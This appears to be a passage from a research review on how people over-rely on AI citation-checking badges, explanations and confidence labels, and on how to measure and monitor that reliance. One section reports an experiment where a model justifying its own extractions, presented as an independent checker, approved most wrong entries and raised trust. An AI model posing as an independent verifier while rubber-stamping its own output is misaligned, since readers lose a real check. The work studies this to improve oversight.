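People would judge equally well with the verdicts or with quotations alone when the verifier's accuracy, *M*, is about 74 per cent. If the verifier is right 90 per cent of the time, they would judge about 82 per cent of sentences correctly with the verdicts and 78 per cent with quotations alone. But of the ten sentences in every hundred that the verifier gets wrong, they would misjudge about 5.5 with the verdicts and 3.6 with quotations alone.

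These figures are only a guide, because people's accuracy would surely differ on easier sentences. But they agree with one result from Jain and colleagues, that some of the fuller displays did better than quotations on sentences where the verifier was more confident.

Jain and colleagues found that showing the verdict when the verifier was confident, and only the quotations when it was not, brought no improvement over a simpler arrangement. In that arrangement, the verifier decided the confident cases by itself and people handled the rest with one kind of display. With quotations as the display, it reached 91.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 87.7 for the verifier alone, although some of the gain may have come from practised participants. The simpler arrangement suits a company that needs labels for a large set of sentences, but it would require a reader to accept every confident badge unchecked.

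### An explanation in place of the source

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to citation checking. An AI system filled in a table of facts from three news articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. The researchers replaced about 30 per cent of the entries with plausible but wrong ones. Each of 162 people marked 15 entries as correct or incorrect, using one of three aids: the full article, the three paragraphs that best matched the entry's wording, or an AI-written explanation.

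Irons and colleagues report how many entries people accepted and how many they judged correctly. The share of wrong entries that people accepted, *b*, follows from those two figures:

*b* = (share accepted − share judged correctly + 0.3) / 0.6

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per entry | 46 | 33 | 25 |
| All entries accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
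| Entries judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Right entries accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong entries accepted (calculated) | 26% | 19% | 60% |

The differences in overall accuracy are small enough to be due to chance, but the groups behaved very differently. People shown the explanation accepted nearly everything, while those shown the paragraphs caught the most errors and also rejected the most good entries.

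Speed does not make up for this. In the scriptwriter's ten minutes, someone working at these rates could judge about 24 entries with explanations, 18 with paragraphs or 13 with the full article. If 30 per cent of the entries were wrong, the person would catch about 2.9 errors with either explanations or the full article, and 4.4 with paragraphs. The drawback of paragraphs is that the person would also wrongly reject about two good entries.

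Irons and colleagues told participants that "a different AI" would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. In fact, they used the same model that had extracted the answers and prompted it to justify each one. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to a verifier that seems independent but approves almost everything. A genuine check would have flagged many of the wrong entries, and far fewer than 60 per cent would have got through.

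On the other hand, the 60 per cent figure may understate how persuasive the false approvals were. For some wrong entries, the model did not follow its instructions and explained why the answer was incorrect. If people rejected most of those, they must have accepted more than 60 per cent of the wrong entries with favourable explanations.

People did not rate the explanation as more trustworthy than the paragraphs or the article. But with the explanation, they trusted the system that had written the entries more, rating it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.3 with the paragraphs and 4.1 with the article. A verifier could similarly increase people's trust in a research assistant without earning much trust itself, and surveying people only about the verifier would miss this effect.

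The choice of aid mattered little for short facts such as a location, but for lists and summaries, people shown explanations accepted more entries and judged fewer correctly than people shown the full article. People shown three paragraphs tended to reject these longer entries, perhaps because the paragraphs did not contain everything they needed. Irons and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory, but the result is consistent with the difficulty verifiers have with sentences that combine several facts.

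### When the source is one click away

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports a more hopeful result. It is a separate study from the experiment on confidence labels by Warren, Eser and colleagues. Each of 208 people saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, with an AI system's verdict of true or false and its certainty as a percentage. The system was wrong about half the claims. For each claim, participants could open two short documents on the same screen with one click each. A third of them also saw an explanation of the verdict, a third saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and the rest saw neither. For each claim, people chose either to use the AI's prediction or to "do more research".

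| | No explanation | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened all the documents | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Used the prediction when it was right | 73% | 76% | 71% |
| Used the prediction when it was wrong | 36% | 39% | 32% |

Overall, 64 per cent of people opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. This is far more checking than in the experiments with ordinary links. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues suggest three reasons: having the documents on the same screen reduced the effort, the explanations pointed to specific evidence, and fact-checking may have felt more serious than answering trivia questions. The second reason can't explain the 83 per cent, because that group had no explanations.

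The design of the task also encouraged reading. The boxes were prominent on the screen, the documents were short, and people had up to five minutes per claim. In early trials, people judged only whether a claim was true, and they read the documents and largely ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question and added the time limit to direct more attention to the system. Even so, people who opened a document may not have read it carefully.

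Explanations made people less likely to open everything but did not measurably change how often they followed wrong predictions. However, each group made only about 280 judgements of wrong predictions, too few to reliably detect a ten-point rise in over-reliance.

### Why the three results differ

These findings conflict less than they seem to. In the newer experiment, by Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, everyone saw a verdict and a certainty score, including the group without explanations. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, that combination was enough to mislead people. The newer experiment measured what an explanation adds to a verdict. It cannot show whether the verdict itself did harm, because no group saw only the documents.

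Access to the source explains another part of the difference. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the explanations could not open the article, so anyone with doubts had to rely on the explanation. In Warren, Shklovski and colleagues' experiment, the documents were available, and some people used the explanation to find fault with the verdict. One wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic." Kim and colleagues similarly found that people followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself. But this protection depends on visible flaws in the explanation, and better models will probably produce fewer of them.

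Access to evidence cannot be the whole explanation, because Jain and colleagues' participants had quotations, links and the open web and still followed wrong verdicts. The decision people faced probably matters too. Jain's participants were supposed to commit to a rating, while Warren, Shklovski and colleagues' participants could choose more research without penalty. That gave them an easy way to act on a slight doubt, which a writer with a deadline doesn't have.

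These findings may all depend on how much effort checking takes. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting people from manipulative chatbots, cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. A quotation beside a claim lets readers check it easily, but an explanation they can't compare with anything only makes the claim easier to accept.

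Adding material alone does not have the same effect. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), AI-written analyses of a recommendation changed neither people's accuracy nor their reliance, whether the analyses appeared all at once or one after another. The amount of text may have been part of the problem. *VArify* (2026) cites a study in which even specialists trusted wrong answers too much when the answers came with helpful-looking diagrams.

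For citations, these results favour putting the source passage next to the claim, where the reader sees it without clicking. The scriptwriter would then read that the council "opened forty cooling centres" and, in the same line of the report, "on paper, though only eleven had staff", and would see the problem without any colour coding. But if the software cut the passage off after "centres", the reader would check the evidence and still be misled, with more confidence than a green line alone would have given. A longer extract with a link to the full page reduces this risk but takes more time to read. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, every display made people slower than working unaided, and the ones with search results or quotations were among the slowest.

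### Warnings, highlights and withheld answers

A developer who wants to keep the verdict can try to make people think harder about it. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three ways of doing this with 400 people. Each person answered two hard logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. About half the advice was good. One group saw it unaltered, and the others saw one of these versions:

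- a standing disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information";
- red and pink highlighting on words to which the model had given a low probability;
- reasoning that led towards an answer without stating it.

This study was cited earlier for finding that highlighting made people reject more correct advice, but its results are less clear-cut. On the logic questions, highlighting helped people resist bad advice. They also followed good advice less often, though that difference could be due to chance. On the jars, highlighting made people significantly less willing to adopt good advice in full. Of the three versions, highlighting had the least effect on reliance, and it lowered people's opinion of the advice.

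The colours may have marked the wrong thing. A language model can give a word a low probability because several other words would do equally well, which has little to do with whether the statement is true. Participants saw a key that labelled red as "uncertain", but they were not told how the software measured uncertainty. A verifier that marks claims a source does not support would be more useful to readers.

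Withholding the answer was the most effective way to get people to keep their own answer when the advice was bad, but it took them significantly longer. In the jar task, it also made some people less likely to use good advice, perhaps because they did not want to do the final calculation themselves. Withholding the answer is not reliably better than showing everything. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which partial AI solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers less than complete solutions did.

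The plain disclaimer was the only version that made people better at separating good advice from bad, and only on the logic questions. It was the same on every answer, so the improvement must have come from people's own reasoning, which is easier on a self-contained puzzle than on a sentence whose source is elsewhere. The result doesn't show that adding a disclaimer is enough, because each person saw it at most four times, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore it.

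None of the versions brought people close to the best possible use of the advice. On the logic questions, people were right 36 per cent of the time alone and 46 per cent with advice. They would have been right 62 per cent of the time if they had always chosen the better of their own answer and the advice.

### Judging before the badge appears

Another approach is to make people commit to a judgement before they see the verdict. Researchers call this a *cognitive forcing function*, a term that also covers other interruptions, such as a delay before the advice appears. According to *AI Watchdog*, in experiments with single decisions, such interruptions have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have. But in a study of 373 people who assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three such interruptions failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly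 among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

Making an initial judgement does not completely protect people from wrong advice either. In both Bo and colleagues' experiment and the logic-puzzle experiment with reversed confidence labels, everyone answered before seeing any advice, and wrong advice still changed some correct answers.

Applied to citations, the method would hide the badge until the reader had opened the source and decided whether it supported the claim. Readers could no longer use the badge to skip sources, which is its main attraction, but they would get a second opinion on each citation. Suppose a reader opens every source and catches 80 of 100 unsupported citations. If the example verifier then flags 80 per cent of the other 20, both would miss only 4. The real number would be higher, because people and verifiers tend to miss the same subtle errors and because some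 readers would stick to a wrong first judgement.

Opening each source before seeing its badge, at a minute per source, would take more than 16 hours for 1,000 citations, which is far too long for background notes. For a court filing with 30 citations, it would take half an hour. A lawyer ought to open those sources anyway, so hiding the badge until afterwards adds almost no work and removes the temptation to skip a source because its badge is green.

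### Showing the case for and against

An interface can also present opposing cases and leave the decision to the reader. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, one group saw two complete outputs from the verifier, one for and one against the sentence being accurate. People did not over-rely on the verifier when it was wrong, but they also did not benefit when it was right. Their overall accuracy was 64.9 per cent, the lowest of any group, though not significantly below that of people working unaided.

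People may have ignored the material. It was twice as long as the next longest display, and nobody had trained the verifier to argue both sides. A version with one good quotation for each side would be a fairer test.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried something similar with harder questions. On the questions where the model was least confident, they showed people its two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. Accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, about the same as the model alone (37.7). The gain was 17 points on questions the model got right and 5 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance.

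People tended to settle on the first of the two answers and discount the second, even when the second was correct, so the order implied a verdict. Randomizing the order might help, but it would also hide which answer the model rated more likely, and people who followed the first answer were often right to do so.

Most citations also have only one side that a program can argue honestly. If a report says that forty centres opened, a program told to argue otherwise can only invent a weakness or repeat a generality. Opposing cases make more sense for claims that sources disagree about, which is roughly what the graph in LeapSpace's Claim Radar is for.

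### Ranked doubts

The last design gives a short list of what might be wrong instead of a verdict or the evidence. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared such a list with ordinary badges in a trial with 18 people. Each person could check only five items in each of two long AI-written texts, such as biographies, before passing the texts to an imaginary teammate. In one text, every sentence had a label of low, medium or high support. For the other, U-Lens listed the doubtful points in order of priority, with a possible reason for each doubt (such as a place name the model might have confused) and a suggested way to check it.

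| Average per person | Support labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes for the whole task | 28.8 | 22.3 |
| Checks spent on text with no error (out of 5) | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Checks that ended in a correct judgement | 62.5% | 72.5% |

With U-Lens, nearly all of the five checks landed on real errors, compared with a little over three with the labels. People were no more accurate, to a statistically significant degree, once they had chosen what to check. The list mainly improved the choice. (The averages for wasted checks and correct judgements imply that Mei and colleagues counted only 16 of the 18 people.)

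Both versions used the same scoring program, which estimated support from signals inside the language model without consulting any source, so the scores alone do not explain the difference. But U-Lens also marked smaller pieces of text, including single names and dates, and looked for contradictions between sentences. The improvement could have come from either of these features, the ranking, or the explanations. A third version that only listed the five lowest-scoring sentences would have been useful.

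People followed the system's recommended way of checking in 43 of 90 cases, and most said they decided each point on the evidence they found. But several stopped reading the unmarked text carefully. One said of an error in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Another participant, when not in a hurry, spent extra time searching the unmarked parts for problems the system might have missed.

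With five checks per text, it was sensible to ignore the unmarked sentences. It would be less sensible for someone with an hour to spare, but a list that ends after a dozen flagged items gives that person no reason to continue. U-Lens lets the reader lower the threshold and see more. A citation tool could go further and add a few randomly chosen unflagged citations to every list, which would also give the reader some idea of how often the verifier misses an error.

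## How should a badge interface be tested?

The experiments described so far measured trust, clicks, time, acceptance or accuracy, usually only two or three at once, which makes their results hard to compare. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice when they should, and found no consensus on which measures to use. Sixteen of the experiments reported the accuracy of people's final decisions, 13 reported over-reliance and only eight under-reliance. The choice of measure matters because the same badge can look good on one and bad on another.

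### What the usual measures can show

Trust questionnaires predict behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance on an AI system explained about 18 per cent of the variation in how often they followed its advice. People who used the underlying evidence more gave lower ratings, so lower trust can accompany better checking.

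Trust can also stay the same while behaviour changes. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) had 200 people pick out fake hotel reviews with an AI system's help. Some also saw highlights on the words that most influenced the advice. Trust was about 4.4 out of 7 with or without highlights. But when people's first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the advice 39 per cent of the time with highlights and 30 per cent without, a difference that only just reached statistical significance.

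Clicks show that someone opened a source, but not that they read it. Decision time is ambiguous, because people may decide quickly when a claim is easy to judge or when they are careless. Both measures are more informative when researchers compare them between good and bad citations. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend tracking follow-up questions and clicks on sources in addition to measures of acceptance.

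A more detailed record of behaviour might reveal over-reliance while it is happening. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) logged the mouse and keyboard activity of 77 people using a chatbot whose answers contained planted errors. In a trip-planning task, people who kept many of the errors typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, while those who kept few did so one to three times and sometimes edited the result. Those who kept few errors also tended to read the task carefully before turning to the chatbot. The link between pasting and errors is partly circular, since anyone who pastes a whole paragraph keeps its errors too. The patterns also varied between tasks. A citation tool could log something more specific, such as how often people paste a quotation without opening its source.

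Acceptance rates, like average trust scores, mean little unless researchers measure them separately for correct and incorrect output. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7 per cent of the time with explanations and 40.0 per cent without, and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

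Even "accepted" can be hard to define for text because, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, a person can rely on one part of an answer and reject another. For a tool that helps people write, the best single outcome to measure is probably the number of unsupported statements in the finished text.

### Several scores from the same decisions

An invented example shows how the measures differ. Readers judge 1,000 citations from the careful assistant, of which 100 are unsupported. They decide whether to accept each one, then see a badge from the example verifier and decide again. Readers who change a decision always change it to match the badge.

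| Badge | Citations | Accepted before the badge | Accepted after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deserved green (supported) | 855 | 684 | 798 |
| False green (unsupported) | 20 | 12 | 16 |
| Deserved red (unsupported) | 80 | 40 | 10 |
| False red (supported) | 45 | 36 | 12 |

Accuracy improves from 76.8 to 88.4 per cent, but a reader who accepted every citation without looking would score 90 per cent, and one who always followed the badge would score 93.5. When most citations are good, readers can score well on accuracy mainly by accepting them.

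Over-reliance falls from 52 to 26 per cent of the unsupported citations (readers accept 16 + 10 out of 100), and under-reliance falls from 20 to 10 per cent of the supported ones (they reject 90 out of 900). Together these rates are much more informative than accuracy, but the totals don't show that acceptance rose from 12 to 16 in the false green row.

These two rates describe reliance on the assistant that wrote the answer. Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures that can describe reliance on the badge. Both count only the cases in which the advice contradicts the person's first judgement:

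relative AI reliance = wrong first judgements that right advice corrected / all wrong first judgements that met right advice

relative self-reliance = right first judgements that survived wrong advice / all right first judgements that met wrong advice

In the example, readers had wrongly rejected 171 citations that then got a correct green badge, and they changed their minds about 114. They had wrongly accepted 40 that then got a correct red badge, and they changed their minds about 30. Relative AI reliance is therefore 144 out of 211, or 68 per cent. Readers had also judged 44 citations correctly before seeing a wrong badge that contradicted them. They kept their judgement on 12 of the 36 with a false red badge and four of the eight with a false green one, so relative self-reliance is 16 out of 44, or 36 per cent.

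By these measures, the readers give in to wrong badges about as readily as they accept correction from right ones. But the measures leave out the 12 unsupported citations that readers had already accepted before a green badge appeared. Schemmer and colleagues exclude such cases because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice or on their own judgment. This is a serious gap for citation badges, since a false green badge may do most of its harm by confirming a mistake that the reader might otherwise have checked.

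Researchers also use the same terms for different calculations. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft research summary by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, cites Schemmer and colleagues but counts all agreement with correct output and all disagreement with incorrect output. That method gives 93 and 25 per cent for the example, instead of 68 and 36.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as spotting a faint signal, separates the ability to tell two things apart from a general readiness to say yes. Let *H* be the share of supported citations that readers accept and *F* the share of unsupported ones. The function *z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. Then

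sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

bias: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A higher *d′* means better discrimination, and a lower *c* means that readers accept more readily.

| | *H* | *F* | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All citations, before badges | 80% | 52% | 0.79 | −0.45 |
| All citations, after badges | 90% | 26% | 1.92 | −0.32 |
| Green citations only, before badges | 80% | 60% | 0.59 | −0.55 |
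| Green citations only, after badges | 93% | 80% | 0.66 | −1.17 |

With badges, readers get much better at telling correct citations from incorrect ones across the full set. Among citations with green badges, this ability barely changes, but readers become much more willing to accept them. The badges sort the citations but don't help readers find the errors that the verifier missed.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a shift in *c* without a significant difference in accuracy or *d′*. They asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. Some had help from an AI system that was right 70 per cent of the time. People who saw the system's recommendation needed less evidence to say that the theme was present, while people who explored the evidence without a recommendation showed no significant shift. Benk and Miller treat the lower threshold as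 a hidden bias, but it may not have been harmful, because people without AI were very reluctant to report a theme. Whether that caution was right depends on how serious each kind of error is. Each person also judged only ten sets in the test phase, too few to estimate anyone's threshold precisely.

### Comparison with an ideal reader

All these scores depend on how a decision turned out. Passi and colleagues describe an alternative, from Fok and Weld, which is to judge whether relying on the system was sensible given how accurate the person and the system usually are. By this standard, the scriptwriter's decision not to check a green citation can be a good one even if it turns out to be unsupported.

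Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn this idea into a measurement by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and knows how often the person and the AI are each right in each kind of case. Suppose readers and badges disagree about 100 citations. Sixty of the disputes are about wording, and the badge is right in 90 per cent of them. The other 40 are about missing context, and the reader is right in 70 per cent of them.

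| Strategy | Follows the badge on | Disputes judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the badge | 60 wording, 40 context | 66 |
| Ideal reader | 60 wording, 0 context | 82 |
| Ideal reader who must follow the badge 70 times | 60 wording, 10 context | 78 |
| Real readers | 50 wording, 20 context | 66 |

The first row is the baseline, the best score available without looking at individual cases (always trusting the reader would score only 34). Good judgement could add at most 16 points (82 − 66), but the real readers gained none of them. They followed the badge 70 times when the ideal was 60, and even perfect choices at that rate would have scored 78. They therefore lost 4 of the 16 points by relying on the badge too much, a *reliance loss* of 25 per cent. They lost the other 12 by following the badge in the wrong disputes, a *discrimination loss* of 75 per cent. A warning that made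 everyone more sceptical could recover at most a quarter of the shortfall, while labels that distinguished wording from context might recover much more.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to published experiments. In one, people answered law school admission questions with AI advice, and Bansal and colleagues, who ran it, suspected over-reliance. People did follow the AI too often, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another, by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than people at spotting fake reviews that even an ideal user would have gained almost nothing from human judgement. That experiment could hardly have shown people and AI together outperforming the AI alone.

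The method has two drawbacks for citations. First, every passage is different, so an ideal reader fitted to the experiment's own data can seem to know every answer in advance. Guo and colleagues deal with this by also calculating a more cautious estimate from groups of similar cases. Second, their ideal user chooses only between the person's answer and the AI's. A reader of citations can also open the source, so the calculation needs to include that option and account for the time it takes.

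### A model trial

A convincing trial would follow people who use citations for their work, such as researchers and journalists. Suppose 500 of them each write one short briefing a week for ten weeks, using an AI answer with 20 citations, each linked to its source. About 10 per cent of the citations are unsupported, which matches this assistant's actual error rate. Experts have already judged every citation. Each of the trial's five arms has 100 randomly assigned participants.

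| Arm | What people see | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| No badge | Citations and links | How well people do unaided |
| Real verifier | The same, with green and red badges | The overall effect of the badges |
| Real verifier with evidence | Badges, with the source passage beside each claim | Whether evidence limits the harm from wrong badges |
| Uninformative badge | As many green and red badges, placed at random | The effect of the colours alone |
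| Perfect badge | Badges that match the experts' judgements | The most that a better verifier could achieve |

If green badges increased acceptance of unsupported citations as much in the uninformative arm as in the real-verifier arm, people would be responding mainly to the colour. If people did little better with perfect badges than with real ones, the developer should work on the interface before improving the verifier. If the budget allows, a sixth arm could show the evidence without any colour, since quotations alone did well in Jain and colleagues' experiment.

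The real verifier should also run in the no-badge arm, with its results hidden. Researchers can then compare how people treat the same citation with and without its green badge. The errors a verifier misses tend to be hard to spot, so comparing them with unsupported citations in general would make the badge look more harmful than it is.

This arrangement also avoids asking people for a judgement before they see the badge, which 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review did. Asking first can change the result. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) found that people missed fewer cancers when they searched a mammogram before seeing the computer's marks than when both appeared together. A badge trial that began with an unaided judgement would therefore probably underestimate false reassurance in ordinary use. *Beyond AI advice*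 shows how to use a control group instead to estimate the influence of advice. If 60 per cent of people accept a bad citation without a badge and 80 per cent accept it with a green one, the badge has changed the decisions of half of the 40 per cent who would otherwise have rejected the citation.

Errors must cost participants money, and the amount should vary. Suppose a check takes one minute of a participant's time, worth 20p, and exposes 80 per cent of errors. By the rule given earlier, checking a red citation from the example verifier is worthwhile if a missed error costs more than 39p, while checking a green one is worthwhile only above about £11. The researchers could deduct £2 from a bonus for each unsupported statement in some weeks and £15 in others, so that participants would do well to check green citations only in the £15 weeks. The researchers should also occasionally ask participants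 how many of 100 green citations they think are unsupported. People who answer "none" and people who answer "two" may both skip a check, but only the second group would know when green citations are worth checking.

Participants should not learn after each citation whether they were right, because few readers find out that quickly in practice. Feedback can also change how people search. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from experiments in which people searched for rare or common visual targets. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, and the shift was larger in experiments that gave feedback after every decision.

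For each arm, the researchers would report the four groups separately: deserved green, false green, deserved red and false red. For each group, they would report what share of citations people opened, what share they accepted, and what share reached the finished briefing. They would also compare the first weeks with the later ones. Raees and Papangelis note that few studies have examined how reliance develops over time.

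### Why false reassurance is hard to study

The most important of the four groups is also the smallest. If 10 per cent of 20 citations are unsupported and the verifier misses 20 per cent of those, each person meets on average

20 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.4 false green badges

in a session. About two people in three would meet none. If all 500 people used the real verifier for one session, they would meet about 200 between them, but 100 people in one arm would meet only 40. With 40 cases in each of two arms, the researchers could reliably detect only a huge effect, such as a rise in acceptance from 60 to 87 per cent. The citations must also come from a large pool, because 200 encounters with the same two errors would show only how people respond to those two.

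Repeating the sessions over eight weeks would show the 100 people in one arm about 320 false green badges. These cases are not independent, because someone who accepts one false badge without checking will probably accept the next. If the correlation between one person's responses is 0.5, the 320 cases carry about as much information as 152 independent ones, which is enough to detect a rise from 60 to 75 per cent about four times in five.

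For the last two weeks, the researchers could switch to a subject on which the verifier does badly. If it caught only 37 per cent of unsupported citations, as Goo and colleagues' threshold did on harder errors, each person would see an average of 1.26 false green badges per session. The switch would also let the researchers measure how soon people notice that green badges have become less reliable.

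The usual shortcut is to include more errors than people would normally meet. Schemmer and colleagues used an AI system that was right 86 per cent of the time, but chose reviews on which it was right only half the time. This gives plenty of errors to analyse, but people may behave differently when errors are common.

The clearest evidence that people miss more targets when targets are rare comes from breast screening. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 cancers and 50 healthy cases to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12 per cent. The setting also changed, so frequency may not explain the whole difference. But Caruso and colleagues found the same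 kind of shift across many experiments, although small studies reported the largest effects and may have inflated the average. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people who labelled data also missed fewer targets and raised more false alarms as targets became more common.

A citation experiment with many errors would probably make readers more suspicious than they are in daily use, so they would catch more errors under green badges and reject more good citations. Extra false green badges would also give them good reason to trust green less. Researchers can reweight the results to match a realistic error rate, but this can't show how the same people would have behaved after weeks of mostly correct badges. An experiment with extra errors is still useful for comparing designs with fewer trials, but its estimate of how many errors readers miss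 needs to be checked in an experiment with the normal error rate.

### What developers should publish

A benchmark score for the verifier is not enough for a reader to judge a badge. Developers should publish at least:

- whether green means that the wording matches, that the source supports the claim or that the claim is true, and which sentences the verifier skips;
- the share of unsupported citations it flags and the share of good ones it wrongly flags, by subject and type of error;
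- who labelled the test citations, and how often the labellers agreed;
- roughly how many of every 100 green citations are unsupported, for the assistant that carries the badge;
- the date of the last change to the verifier or its threshold, and whether the developer also used the verifier to train the assistant;
- what people did with right and wrong badges of each colour in a user trial.

The product should show how many of every 100 green citations are unsupported. Developers will need to update this number more often than the other figures because it depends on the assistant and the kind of question as well as the verifier.

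### What to monitor after release

Users will mostly complain about false red badges, because a reader who opens the source can see that the citation is good. Readers seldom discover false green badges, so developers need people to audit a random sample of green citations. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) illustrates the advantage in a simulation of checks on US food-assistance payments. When reviewers also examined some of the cases the AI had not flagged, they could find errors it had missed, so the results depended less on the AI's ability to detect errors.

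An audit of 400 green citations a month would find about nine unsupported ones if the true rate were 2.3 per cent and about 33 if it rose to 8.3 per cent, a change that would be easy to notice. A rise to 3.5 per cent would produce about 14, which could easily be chance in a single month, so developers should also combine several months' results. They need separate samples for important subjects, because a good average can hide a poor record in medicine or law.

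The share of badges that are red takes less work to track, since it needs no human judgement. With the example verifier, it would rise from 12.5 to 27.5 per cent if unsupported citations rose from 10 to 30 per cent. A stricter threshold could produce the same rise, so a change in this figure should prompt an audit. Developers can also record how often people open the sources behind green and red citations. If people open fewer of the red ones, they may be losing patience with false alarms.

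An employer could go further and plant known errors in its staff's work. Airport security already does this (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*). Software projects images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, tells screeners immediately when they have spotted one, and records how well each person does. In the paper's own experiments, students searching for a rare letter among similar ones found more of the real targets when the researchers added trials with known targets and feedback. Planted errors can therefore improve checking as well as measure it, but they will then measure people who are more alert than usual. The benefit also depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the real ones, so invented quotations would probably do little to help staff notice a real quotation with its context missing.

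Planting errors takes a lot of effort that may be better spent elsewhere. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve cancer detection compared with having two people screen each case. For citations that matter, an employer might do better to pay a second person to open the sources. If the employer does plant errors, staff should agree to this beforehand, and the software must reveal each planted citation before anyone can publish it.
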